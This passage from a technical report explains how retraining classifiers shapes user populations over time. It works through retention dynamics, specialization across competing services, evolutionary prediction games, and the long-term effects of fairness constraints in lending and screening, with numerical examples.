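| Invest when it pays, with one rule for groups that need different ones | high in one group and low in the other, or alternating | errors fall mainly on the group that the rule doesn't suit |
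| Copy successful people in their own group only | settles overall, while the groups' odds keep their initial ratio | same error rates in every group |
| Truly improve just enough to pass, while the model labels its own data | rises at first, then falls back towards where it began if the convexity conditions hold | rises towards everyone |
| Fake just enough to pass, while the model labels its own data | never changes | rises towards everyone |

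## Populations that join or leave the system

Users can respond to a classifier by leaving, as well as by changing their qualifications or features as in the last section. If a speech recogniser keeps mistranscribing someone because of their accent, that person may go back to typing. The next model then has one fewer speaker with that accent in its training data, and it may work slightly less well for those who remain.

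Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this loop for a service that doesn't know which group each user belongs to. Let U be the number of users in a group, L the group's average loss, and r(L) its retention rate, which falls as the loss rises. If b new users join the group in each round, then

U(t+1) = r(L)U(t) + b.

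The service retrains on all its current users, so each group influences the classifier in proportion to its share of users, n. When a group shrinks, the next classifier has a higher loss on that group, so more of its members leave.

### How a small imbalance grows

In Hashimoto and colleagues' simplest example, everyone in one group has the outcome −1 and everyone in the other has +1. The service gives all users the same forecast θ, and the loss is the squared error. The best forecast is the average outcome, which is the share of users in the +1 group minus the share in the −1 group.

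When the groups are the same size, the forecast is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. With a retention rate of exp(−L), 37% of each group stays, and each group levels off at b/(1 − 0.37), or about 1.58b users. This equilibrium is fair because the groups have the same loss and the same number of users.

Now suppose that the +1 group is slightly larger, so that θ is slightly above 0. Its loss is (1 − θ)², or about 1 − 2θ, and the other group's loss is about 1 + 2θ. The retention rates are therefore about e⁻¹(1 + 2θ) and e⁻¹(1 − 2θ). The groups already differed in size by the factors 1 + θ and 1 − θ, so the imbalance among the people who stay is about 3θ. But those people make up only a fraction e⁻¹ of the next population. The rest are new arrivals, who come in equal numbers from both groups. Hence

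θ(t+1) ≈ (3/e)θ(t) ≈ 1.10θ(t).

The equal state is unstable because every small imbalance grows by about 10% a round. The table shows the results of the exact equations, starting from a 55–45 split, with 100 arrivals per group in each round.

| Round | Larger group | Smaller group | Smaller group's share | Larger group's loss | Smaller group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 142 | 45% | 0.81 | 1.21 |
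| 10 | 216 | 129 | 37% | 0.56 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 368 | 112 | 23% | 0.22 | 2.35 |
| 30 | 788 | 105 | 12% | 0.06 | 3.11 |

As the forecast approaches the larger group's outcome, the smaller group's loss approaches 4. Only 1.8% of its members then stay from one round to the next, so its count settles at b/(1 − e⁻⁴), or 1.02 times its arrivals per round. The larger group's loss approaches zero, so almost none of its members leave, and it grows by nearly b users a round without limit. The smaller group's share of users therefore goes to zero, even though b of its members still arrive each round.

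That limit depends on every user staying when the loss is zero. If one user in twenty left each round regardless of the loss, the larger group would stop growing and the smaller group's share would settle at about 6%.

### Why users who leave sooner can restore the balance

The imbalance can shrink if users are less tolerant of errors. Suppose the retention rate is exp(−2L). The imbalance among the people who stay is 5θ instead of 3θ, but they make up only e⁻², or 13.5%, of the next population. Each round multiplies the imbalance by 5/e², or 0.68, so the equal state is stable. New arrivals, who come equally from both groups, now restore the balance faster than departures upset it.

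For a retention rate of exp(−cL), the multiplier is (1 + 2c)e⁻ᶜ, which exceeds 1 for every c between 0 and about 1.26. The equal state is therefore unstable in this example whenever the retention rate there is above about 28%, and most services would hope to keep more users than that.

With retention exp(−2L), the system returns to the equal state only after small disturbances. It also has an unstable equilibrium at which one group has five times as many users as the other, or about 83% of the total. If one group starts with a larger lead than this, and its starting number of users is well over five times its own arrivals, it takes over as before.

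### The general condition

Hashimoto and colleagues give a condition for any number of groups and any strongly convex loss. Suppose that K groups have equal numbers of users and equal losses at an equilibrium. The largest eigenvalue of the system there is

r(L) + |r′(L)|μ/K,

where r′ is the slope of the retention curve. The equilibrium is unstable if this number exceeds 1. The number μ measures how strongly the groups' interests conflict. It is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix whose entries give the fall in one group's loss when another group gets slightly more weight in training. In the forecasting example, extra weight for a group lowers its own loss at a rate of 2 and raises the other's at the same rate. This makes μ equal to 4, and the formula gives e⁻¹ + 4e⁻¹/2, which is 3/e again.

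If one classifier were the best for every group, μ would be zero and the equal state would be stable for any retention rate below 1. Conflict between groups is more destabilizing when many users stay, because imbalance from past rounds carries over into the next. Since μ is never negative, the system drifts away from an unstable equal state steadily in one direction, and retraining in smaller steps would slow the drift but not stop it.

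With absolute error instead of squared error, no retention curve can make the equal state stable, because the best forecast is the median, which jumps to the larger group's outcome as soon as that group has one more user than the other.

### Simulated and surveyed users

To test the idea on a classifier, Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of users whose features follow Gaussian distributions with different means. One straight boundary classifies both groups accurately, but the best boundary for either group alone is right only half the time for the other. Each group started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 more per round, and users left at a rate equal to their group's error rate.

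The first classifiers were about equally accurate for both groups. Chance differences in accuracy then left one group slightly smaller, and retraining began to favour the larger one. After 500 rounds, almost none of the training data came from the smaller group. In most of ten runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell quickly after about 300 rounds, whereas a robust training method described in a later section kept it at about 80%. The smaller group still had users but was outnumbered, because under these rules a group with a 50% error rate levels off at 2,000 users, while one with a 1% error rate would level off at 100,000.

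The 2018 study involved real users only through a survey. Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects and reported whether they would use the system's suggestions for their own writing. From 1,000 responses, the researchers estimated retention at each mix and simulated the later rounds. With ordinary training, the median retention rate for African-American English was 0.7.

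This is weak evidence about actual departures. The workers did not choose the dialect they typed in, and saying they would use the system again did not commit them to doing so. Their comments also suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. If so, the loss that the service minimises predicts only imperfectly who will leave.

Later theory has found conditions under which a single service keeps both groups. *Stay or Stray* (2026) studies a recommender that retrains on two groups of users, each with an average list of features μ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes its spread. The system converges to full retention of both groups if

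μ₁ᵀN⁻¹μ₂ < 0

and this product stays below some fixed negative number at every possible combination of retention levels. Here N is a weighted sum of the two covariance matrices plus a regularisation term, and its weights depend on how many users of each group remain. The condition means that the groups' averages point in clearly different directions once N has adjusted for spread, so the recommender can tell the groups apart and serve each of them well. If each group's features are equally spread in all directions, the requirement is simply that the two averages lie more than 90 degrees apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still keep everyone.

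### Several services to choose from

A user who leaves one service may join another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models groups that divide their use among several services, each of which retrains on the users it has. Let nᵢ be group i's share of all users, aᵢⱼ the fraction of the group's use that goes to service j, and Lᵢ(θⱼ) the group's average loss under that service's classifier. Each group's fractions add up to 1, but one service can be a fixed "null" service that represents opting out.

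Dean and colleagues make only weak assumptions about how groups and services behave. They call a group risk-reducing if, with the classifiers held fixed, its shift between services never raises its average loss. A service is risk-reducing if, with its users held fixed, its update never raises their average loss. A service that retrains fully or uses gradient descent with suitably small steps is risk-reducing. So is a group that multiplies each aᵢⱼ by exp(−γLᵢ(θⱼ)), for some positive γ, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

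Their argument rests on the total risk, which is the average loss across all users and services:

total risk = Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢ aᵢⱼ Lᵢ(θⱼ).

The total risk is the sum of the groups' average losses, weighted by group size, and also the sum of the services' average losses, weighted by their numbers of users. Groups therefore lower it when they move to services that suit them better, and services lower it when they retrain. As long as the two sides move in turn, the total risk never rises. Mathematicians call such a quantity a potential. It works like the height of a ball rolling downhill, which comes to rest only where no small move leads lower.

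The losses of particular groups and services can still rise along the way. If a service retrains to suit its largest group, its other users may be worse off until they switch to another service.

The stronger results require both sides to be "risk minimising in the limit", meaning that, if the other side stays fixed, each keeps lowering its loss until it reaches the minimum. An equilibrium is then stable if it is an isolated local minimum of the total risk, with every nearby state having a higher total, and not stable if some nearby state has a lower one. Unlike the convergence theorem for repeated retraining, this result does not require a limit on how strongly people respond, but it assumes that people's features and outcomes stay the same when they switch. In the models of several learners discussed earlier, predictions changed the outcomes, and retraining could diverge or become chaotic.

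### Which splits last

If the groups at −1 and +1 have two services instead of one, and each group divides its use equally, both services forecast 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If slightly more of the +1 group's use goes to one service, and slightly more of the −1 group's use to the other, the forecasts move apart. Each group then gets a better forecast from the service it already favours, and more of its use goes there. Eventually one service forecasts 1, the other forecasts −1, and nobody has any loss. The equal state is unstable, as it was with one service, but leaving it now helps both groups.

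Dean and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when the losses are strongly convex. For any fixed set of classifiers, the total risk is a linear function of the fractions aᵢⱼ. If every service uses the best classifier for its current users, the total risk is the minimum of many such linear functions, so it is concave. It therefore reaches its lowest value at a corner of the set of possible splits, where each group uses a single service. Such a split is stable if every group strictly prefers the service it uses, and not stable if any group would do better elsewhere.

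A group can keep dividing its use among several services only if all of them give it the lowest loss any classifier could. Even then, stability depends on how the group chooses among equally good services, and arbitrarily small changes in the losses can end the split. If all groups want the same classifier and choose at random among identical services, the system has no equilibrium, because users keep switching.

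Several ways of splitting users between services can be stable, and some are much worse than others. In an example adapted from Dean and colleagues, groups A, B and C have outcomes 0, 1 and 5 and make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users. Two services forecast the outcome under squared error.

| Split | Forecasts | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in C | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B share a service, C has its own | 0.5 and 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.23 |
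| A has its own service, B and C share one | 0 and 1.73 | 0 | 0.53 | 10.71 | 1.31 |

Both splits are stable. In the second, B's members are 0.73 away from their forecast and would be 1 away from the other service's forecast, so they stay. The second split's total risk is nearly six times as high as the first's, and most of it falls on the smallest group. With other group sizes and outcomes, the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

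Dean and colleagues define the social optimum as the state with the lowest total risk. Finding it amounts to k-means clustering, the problem of sorting data points into clusters around k centres, with groups as the points and services as the centres. This problem is NP-hard even for two centres, so no known method solves every case quickly. Users and services that each respond only to current conditions will reach at least a local minimum, but they can't be expected to find the social optimum. The social optimum may also be bad for a small group, because total risk weights each group's loss by its size.

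Adding a service can move the system out of a bad split. Suppose one service divides into two identical copies, each with half its users. If the original classifier was not ideal for every group it served, this state is unstable, and a small disturbance leads to a lower total risk. In the second row of the table, dividing the service that B and C share would let each group have its own, and the total risk would fall to zero.

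Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and repeated such divisions until there were as many services as groups. The total risk fell, but some groups had a higher loss after a new service joined. They also simulated three services that predicted commuting times from 2018 California census records for six racial groups, which each made up between 1.2% and 61% of the population. The groups started out divided almost evenly among the services, and each group ended up using only one. The records determined how well a classifier fitted each group, but the researchers assumed the rule for switching between services.

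Specialised services may predict better for everyone but leave the population segregated. Dean and colleagues say that whether this is acceptable depends on the application. They cite streaming services and social networks whose users differ by country, age or sex, but don't claim that retraining is the main cause of these differences.

### Accuracy as fitness

In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) again consider a single service, using a model from evolutionary biology. A group's fitness is the classifier's expected accuracy on its members. A group's share of users grows if its fitness is above average, for instance because satisfied users invite friends, and shrinks if it is below average. The paper's simulations use the same replicator equation as Raab and Liu's model of copying, with accuracy in place of success.

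At an equilibrium of the game, the service is equally accurate for all surviving groups, so an auditor would find that it meets a common fairness standard. Saig and Rosenfeld point out that the service might meet the standard only because it drove out the groups it served badly.

If the service never retrains, the group with the highest accuracy under the original classifier eventually displaces all the others. Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate for one group and 80% for another that starts at the same size. Each round then multiplies the ratio of the first group's size to the second's by 0.9/0.8. After 20 rounds the first group has 91% of the users, and overall accuracy has risen from 85% to 89% without any improvement in the classifier, because a larger share of the users are easier to classify.

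Retraining does not prevent one group from taking over if the service always finds the most accurate classifier available. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that stable equilibria exist in this case, that only one group survives at each, and that overall accuracy there is at least as high as at the start. States in which several groups have equal accuracy may exist but are unstable. Which group survives can depend on the starting shares and the kind of classifier.

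The proof resembles the one for several services. The overall accuracy of any fixed classifier is linear in the groups' shares. The best available accuracy is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. Its slopes are the differences between the groups' accuracies, so the shares always move in a direction that increases it. Because it is convex, it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible shares. At a corner, each group uses only one service if there are several, and only one group remains if there is a single service.

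More data and computing power would not change this. Even if a perfectly trained classifier could treat each group separately, a group with more predictable outcomes would still displace one with noisier outcomes. If the best achievable accuracy were exactly equal for all groups, any mix of groups would persist until something else disturbed it.

### How imperfect learning lets groups coexist

Real services don't find the most accurate classifier because they minimise a substitute loss that is easier to optimise, they have limited data, and some of their models memorise the training examples. Saig and Rosenfeld show that each of these imperfections can make a mixed population possible. They call a mix beneficial if overall accuracy is higher with both groups present than with either alone.

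One example of a substitute loss uses a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary and is penalised for points on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. When its preference for simple boundaries is strong enough, the classifier is biased towards the more common class. Most people in one group belong to the negative class, and most people in the other belong to the positive class. If the classifier is trained on either group alone, it makes mistakes on that group's rarer class. If it is trained on equal numbers of both groups, the two biases cancel and it makes no mistakes.

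This mix is also stable. If the mostly negative group grows, the boundary shifts into the positive class. The growing group's positive members lie close to the boundary, while the other group's mostly lie far from it, so the growing group loses more accuracy and shrinks back.

The result depends on the strength of the preference for simple boundaries. When three quarters of each group belonged to its common class, a strength of 10 made the mix unstable, and a strength of 100 made it the only stable outcome. At 1,000, the system had five equilibria, and the mix was still stable, but so was each group on its own.

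For memorisation, the example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each person the label of the most similar person in the training data. Each group again has a common class and a rare one, and the labels in its common class are partly wrong. With 80% of each group in its common class and 20% of those labels flipped at random, the formulas of Saig and Rosenfeld give these accuracies:

| Training data | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B |
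|---|---|---|
| Only A | 74.4% | 80.0% |
| Half A, half B | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Only B | 80.0% | 74.4% |

Each group does better on data from the other, because the other group's labels are clean where its own are noisy. If one group has nearly taken over, the smaller group therefore has higher accuracy and grows back, so the mix is stable. The mix is not beneficial, because its accuracy is 73.1%, while either group alone would have 74.4%. Taking a majority vote among three or five neighbours instead of copying one can make the mix both stable and beneficial.

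Limited data alone gave a weaker result, in which a mix of the two groups is beneficial but unstable. In an example with classes that a boundary can separate perfectly, the average error after training on N people from one group is at least 1/(8N), if N is 21 or more. With equal numbers from both groups, it is at most 2(3/4)ᴺ. For N = 50, these bounds are 0.25% and about 0.0001%. Saig and Rosenfeld suspect that statistical effects of this kind rarely produce stability on their own.

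They also show that a service can deliberately stabilise a mix of user groups. If the target shares are n\* and the current shares are n, the service trains as though the shares were 2n\* − n. With a target of half and half, a group that has grown to 60% counts as 40% in training, so the classifier becomes less accurate for that group and the group shrinks back. The proof applies to a service that otherwise finds the most accurate classifier. The service must also know which group each user belongs to and which mix is an equilibrium.

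The experiments use standard image collections, with groups of pictures in place of groups of people. In one experiment, the first group was ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 and the second was mirror images. A neural network reached 92.6% accuracy when only one group remained and 93.5% when the two were evenly mixed. The even mix was unstable, but reweighting the training data stabilised it in simulation.

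The other experiment used handwritten digits, with mostly even digits in one group and mostly odd digits in the other. Saig and Rosenfeld gave wrong labels to a fifth of the images of each group's more common digits. The network memorised 98.7% of the training labels, and the groups coexisted at a stable and beneficial mix with 80.4% accuracy. The label noise limited accuracy to at most 84%. These results show that ordinary neural networks can produce the predicted accuracy curves, but not how users respond to accuracy, because the replicator equation determined that response.

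Saig and Rosenfeld caution that their theorems establish extinction only in the limit and don't give the speed of the decline or the state at any particular time. They also assume that each person belongs to one fixed group, that people within a group don't change, and that the service trains only on current users.

They also assume that no outside force keeps a group from dying out. Steady recruitment would be such a force, and it can change whether the equal state is stable, as Hashimoto and colleagues' forecasting example shows. Without new arrivals, each round would multiply a small imbalance by 3 when retention is exp(−L) and by 5 when it is exp(−2L), so the equal state would be unstable in both cases. With equal arrivals from both groups, the multipliers fall to 1.10 and 0.68, so the equal state becomes stable only in the second case.

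## Why a guarantee that holds at each step can fail over time

In Saig and Rosenfeld's model, a service can pass an audit for equal accuracy because it has driven out the groups it served badly. Any one-step guarantee has this weakness. Let C(d, θ) be the guaranteed condition, for example that the classifier θ accepts the same fraction of both groups in population d. Passing every audit shows only that C(d(t), θ(t)) holds in each round t. The condition does not limit the next population, Tr(d(t), θ(t)), and to pass the next audit, the institution only needs a classifier that meets the condition on that population. For demographic parity such a classifier always exists, because an institution can accept half of each group whether 60% of both groups are qualified or 60% of one and nobody in the other.

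Most institutions in this section follow a myopic policy, meaning that in each round they pick the most profitable or most accurate classifier that meets the condition and ignore its effect on later rounds. The problem extends beyond parity between groups. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) argues that randomness and network effects can produce long-term unfairness even when every short-term decision is fair, efficient and meritocratic.

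Whether a constraint helps or harms depends on the transition map. Researchers have worked this out for three parts of the population state: people's scores, each group's share of users, and each group's qualification rate.

### A fair lending rule that lowers scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, followed a group's credit scores through a single round of lending. A borrower who repays gains points and one who defaults loses points, while rejected applicants keep their scores. In their simulation a repayment adds 75 points and a default takes away 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of

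75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive when p is above 2/3. The bank has more to lose. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at p = 0.8. Loans to people with p between 2/3 and 0.8 would raise their scores on average, but a bank that pursues only profit doesn't make them.

A fairness constraint that makes the bank accept more of a disadvantaged group first adds the applicants just below the bank's cutoff. If the constraint requires the bank to go further, the extra borrowers are more likely to be hurt than helped. Liu and colleagues plot the group's average score change against its acceptance rate and call the result the outcome curve. The curve rises to a peak and then falls, and it can drop below zero.

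Suppose, for illustration, that repayment probabilities in group B range evenly from 0 to 1, and in group A from 0.8 to 1. If the bank accepts the best fraction a of group B, the last person accepted repays with probability 1 − a. Adding up the expected changes gives an average over the whole group of

75a − 112.5a².

Without a constraint, the bank accepts 20% of group B, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. The largest possible rise is 12.5 points, at an acceptance rate of 33%. Above 67%, the average score falls.

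Under demographic parity, the bank accepts the same fraction a of each group. Its profit is highest when the last people it accepts from the two groups have an average repayment probability, weighted by group size, of 0.8. If n is group B's share of applicants, this happens at a = 1/(1 + 4n).

| Group B's share of applicants | Acceptance rate under parity | Average score change in group B |
|---|---|---|
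| 50% | 33% | +12.5 |
| 20% | 56% | +6.9 |
| 10% | 71% | −3.8 |

The smaller group B is, the less the bank loses by lending to it too freely, and the more it would lose by turning away good borrowers in group A. So it meets the constraint mainly by raising group B's acceptance rate. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if the disadvantaged group is small enough, parity can push its acceptance rate past the point where its average score starts to fall, provided the rate the bank would choose for the other group lies beyond that point.

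Equal opportunity is milder in this example. With group B at 10% of applicants, the bank would accept 56% of the group's applicants and the group's average score would rise by 6.7 points, compared with 10.5 points under no constraint. Liu and colleagues show that equal opportunity avoids harm more often than parity when one group's score distribution is a downward-shifted copy of the other's and repayment rises linearly with score.

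In other cases equal opportunity makes the bank accept fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would without the constraint. Suppose 30% of group B is certain to repay and the rest certain to default, while half of group A repays with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.7. An unconstrained bank accepts 30% of group B and half of group A, which includes everyone in group B who would repay but only 56% of those in group A who would. If the groups are equally large, the bank can equalise these shares at the lowest cost by turning away people in group B who are certain to repay, which cuts the group's acceptance rate to 17%.

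Liu and colleagues tested the rules on American credit scores from 2003, with a population 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants. Equal opportunity and unconstrained lending both raised it, by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered it. A bank with such high losses lends only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying, so a constraint can expand lending much further before it does harm.

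Constraints can also help when the scores are wrong. If the bank systematically underestimates a group's scores, it accepts too few people from that group, and a rule that raises the acceptance rate partly corrects the mistake. But the model leaves out any harm from rejection itself. Liu and colleagues also limited it to one round because they thought that background economic conditions might outweigh the effect of lending over longer periods.

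### When the fairer rule is better for both sides

A bank can also reach parity by holding the advantaged group back. In the first row of the table, the bank cuts group A's acceptance rate from 100% to 33%, and the group's average gain falls from 52.5 points to 22.5. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compare this kind of fairness, which they call egalitarian, with a Rawlsian kind that reduces the burden on the worse-off group and never lowers anyone's acceptance rate.

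Valdrighi and colleagues adapt lending dynamics from Liu and colleagues but examine the lender's later losses as well as the applicants' scores. Their lender chooses a classifier by giving weight λ to fairness and 1 − λ to its own loss on current data. A larger λ always increases the lender's loss at first. Applicants then respond, and the same classifier is applied to the changed population. Valdrighi and colleagues look for cases in which a larger λ leaves the lender or the applicants better off after this change, and neither worse off.

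The applicant at the bank's break-even point shows why this can happen. At p = 0.8, a loan brings no expected profit today. If the borrower repays, and repaying raises their probability of repaying the next loan to 0.85, that next loan has an expected profit of

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25,

where 1 is the profit on a repaid loan. If the borrower defaults, the bank can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. Accepting this person therefore adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to the bank's later profit. The borrower also gains on average, because 0.8 is above 2/3.

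Valdrighi and colleagues study a lender that counts only profits and losses on the loans it makes, in a setting where repayment improves people's prospects. They prove that under Rawlsian fairness, for every weight below some positive level, some larger weight is at least as good for both sides and better for one. For egalitarian fairness, the result also requires that the lender gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the other. Small weights also did worse in their simulation with American credit scores.

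This is compatible with the harm that parity did in the 2018 simulation, because the theorem shows that giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake, but not that full parity is necessarily best. Lowering the bar from 0.8 towards 2/3 benefits the newly accepted borrowers on average, but lowering it much further does not.

A lender that judges itself by accuracy can gain even when nobody improves. Suppose that wrongly accepting someone costs 4 and wrongly rejecting someone costs 1, which again puts the break-even probability of repaying at 0.8. Repaying leaves a person's probability unchanged, but defaulting cuts it to 0.3. At the break-even point, the lender expects a cost of 0.8 whether it accepts or rejects the person. After a default, it can reject that person at an expected cost of only 0.3, because it is now more confident about them. Accepting people at the break-even point therefore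 lowers its expected later cost from 0.8 to 0.7 per person, entirely because those who default are worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that when costs are based on accuracy, a lender's gain is not evidence that applicants have benefited.

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) tracks the institution's costs over several steps. It finds that the loss from a fairness constraint is largely temporary, because early acceptances raise the disadvantaged group's scores, and that fairness and profit eventually align if the institution can absorb the initial loss. The constraint applies to the gap between the groups' average scores at the end of the period, so it already covers a longer horizon than a one-step guarantee.

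### Equal treatment and unequal departure

The lending models keep group sizes fixed. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) studied what fairness constraints do when people can leave. They used the user dynamics of Hashimoto and colleagues, in which a group with retention rate r and b new arrivals per round levels off at b/(1 − r) users.

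Suppose, for example, that a medical screening tool can perfectly identify a condition that 60% of group A and 30% of group B have. Users who get a wrong result are more likely to stop using the tool, and a group with error rate L has a retention rate of 0.9 − L. Each group gains 100 users a round. With no constraint, the tool makes no errors, so both groups have a retention rate of 0.9 and level off at 100/0.1 = 1,000 users each.

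Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same fraction, a, of both groups. When a is between 30% and 60%, the tool misses 0.6 − a of group A and wrongly flags a − 0.3 of group B. If group A has even slightly more users, setting a to 60% minimizes total errors, leaving group A with no errors and group B with an error rate of 30%. Group B's retention rate then falls to 0.6, and the group shrinks until it levels off at 100/0.4 = 250 users, or 20% of the total, even though parity holds in every round. If group B had started with more users, group A would have shrunk instead.

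Here the parity constraint creates the feedback. Without it, the tool can give each group its own best threshold, and these thresholds don't depend on group size. Parity ties the two thresholds together, so the tool has to compromise between the groups, and the compromise favours the larger one.

Zhang and colleagues call the general pattern the monotonicity condition. Whenever a group's share of users rises, the institution's new choice raises that group's retention rate and lowers the other group's. Suppose the groups start with sizes proportional to their arrivals and both are growing, as they would be in a new service. If the condition holds and one group has a higher retention rate in the first round, its share rises in every later round and the retention gap keeps widening. If the rates are equal in the first round, the shares never change.

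The condition holds whenever the loss that the institution minimises is also what makes people leave, as long as a change in shares changes each group's loss. To see why, let group A's share rise from n to n′, and let its loss go from L_A to L′_A while the other group's goes from L_B to L′_B. Each choice is the best for its own shares, so

nL_A + (1 − n)L_B ≤ nL′_A + (1 − n)L′_B

n′L′_A + (1 − n′)L′_B ≤ n′L_A + (1 − n′)L_B.

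Adding the two lines and simplifying gives

L′_A − L_A ≤ L′_B − L_B.

If group A's loss had risen, group B's would have risen at least as much, and the institution would have done better to keep its old choice. So group A's loss must have fallen. Group B's must then have risen, or the new choice would already have been better at the old shares. The argument holds with or without a fairness constraint, provided any constraint permits the same choices at both sets of shares.

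Zhang and colleagues apply it to thresholds on a single score under three rules: one threshold for everyone, demographic parity, and a rule they call equal opportunity. Their equal opportunity rule equalises false positive rates, the fractions of unqualified people whom the classifier accepts. Elsewhere in this report, equal opportunity means equal acceptance rates among qualified people, but Zhang and colleagues note that the analysis is essentially the same for either. In the screening example, a perfect tool already satisfies their rule because it has no false positives. The rule forces a compromise when the scores of qualified and unqualified people overlap, as they do in the theorem.

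If the score distributions stay fixed, the thresholds settle and the retention rates approach limits r_A and r_B. Each group then levels off at b/(1 − r), so the ratio of their shares approaches

n_A/n_B = (b_A/b_B) × (1 − r_B)/(1 − r_A).

In the screening example, this ratio is 0.4/0.1 = 4. Small differences in retention have a larger effect when retention is high. With equal arrivals, retention rates of 0.99 and 0.98 give a ratio of 2, while rates of 0.51 and 0.50 give 1.02. If a group has new arrivals, its share goes to zero only if the other group's retention rate approaches 1, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' example.

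The same formula gives the remedy. If r_A = r_B, the ratio of the groups' shares equals the ratio of their arrivals, so an institution preserves the shares by equalising whatever makes people leave. When errors drive people away, that means equalising error rates. In the screening example, this rule would allow the perfect tool and keep both groups at 1,000 users.

Demographic parity preserves the groups' shares when people leave because they are rejected, since equal acceptance rates then lead to equal retention. Zhang and colleagues mention loan and job applications as settings where this is plausible. Equal opportunity would not preserve the shares if one group had fewer qualified members, because that group would still be rejected more often overall. This may be why women gradually stopped applying under equal opportunity in Palit and colleagues' simulation.

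People may also stay or leave depending on whether the institution rewards the qualified more than the unqualified. Zhang and colleagues measure this by the fraction of a group that is qualified and accepted minus the fraction that is unqualified and accepted, which equals q − L, the group's qualification rate minus its error rate. Equal error rates would then no longer preserve the groups' shares. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other were qualified, the measure would still differ by 0.3 between the groups.

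When several factors matter, the institution can search for pairs of decision rules under which the ratio of the groups' sizes settles close to the ratio of their arrivals. To do this, it needs a model of why people leave. In a simulation where Zhang and colleagues allowed small departures from the ideal ratio, the groups' shares missed the target at first, because the method constrains only the ratio that the groups eventually settle into. A one-step audit might have failed the method in those early rounds.

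Their main simulations used artificial score distributions and assumed that errors drove people to leave. One group came to dominate under each of three rules: parity, equal false positive rates and a common threshold. This sometimes happened even when the other group had more arrivals. Under equal error rates, each group's share of the population matched its share of arrivals throughout the tested range. They also proved that the imbalance can grow faster when decisions slowly change people's features, even if members of a badly served group work to improve their own results. The rules for staying and leaving are assumptions in both the theory and the simulations.

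### One constraint, two opposite effects

A group's qualification rate can change even if nobody leaves. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* describes this change with four probabilities for each group. An unqualified person becomes qualified in the next round with probability T₀₀ if the institution rejects them and T₀₁ if it accepts them. A qualified person stays qualified with probability T₁₀ after a rejection and T₁₁ after an acceptance. Each probability combines the effects of effort, cost, support and anything else that affects how people respond.

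Let A₀ be the fraction of unqualified people that the institution accepts, and A₁ the fraction of qualified people. The group's qualification rate then follows

q(t+1) = g₀(1 − q(t)) + g₁q(t), where

g₀ = T₀₀(1 − A₀) + T₀₁A₀ and g₁ = T₁₀(1 − A₁) + T₁₁A₁.

Acceptance can help people qualify, for instance by giving them money or experience. The paper calls this the "leg-up" effect, and it dominates when T₀₁ ≥ T₀₀ and T₁₁ ≥ T₁₀. Acceptance can also make people complacent. This "lack of motivation" effect dominates when both inequalities are reversed.

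To see how much the direction matters, suppose an institution accepts a fixed fraction a of each group, regardless of who is qualified. The probabilities for group B are given below, and each is 0.12 higher for group A.

| | Acceptance helps: after rejection | Acceptance helps: after acceptance | Acceptance weakens effort: after rejection | Acceptance weakens effort: after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
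| An unqualified person becomes qualified | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A qualified person stays qualified | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When acceptance helps, group B's rate follows q(t+1) = 0.2(1 + a) + 0.4q(t) and settles at (1 + a)/3, where q(t+1) = q(t). When acceptance weakens effort, group B's rate settles at (2 − a)/3. In both cases, group A's rate settles 0.2 higher at the same acceptance rate.

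The institution at first accepts 60% of group A and 40% of group B. It then adopts demographic parity and accepts 50% of each.

| Effect of acceptance | Acceptance rates (A, B) | Long-run q in A | Long-run q in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 60%, 40% | 0.733 | 0.467 | 0.267 |
| Helps | 50%, 50% | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Weakens effort | 60%, 40% | 0.667 | 0.533 | 0.133 |
| Weakens effort | 50%, 50% | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.200 |

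Parity narrows the gap by a quarter when acceptance helps and widens it by half when acceptance weakens effort. In both cases, parity holds in every round after the change, and so does equal opportunity, because the institution accepts half of the qualified people in each group. An auditor who saw only acceptance rates could not tell the two cases apart.

The remaining gap of 0.2 comes from group A's better chances of becoming and staying qualified, which parity does not affect. By accepting more of group A, the original policy widened this gap when acceptance helps and narrowed it when acceptance weakens effort. In the second case, switching to parity quickly widens the gap, from 0.133 to 0.173 after one round and 0.196 after three.

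### What the theorems add

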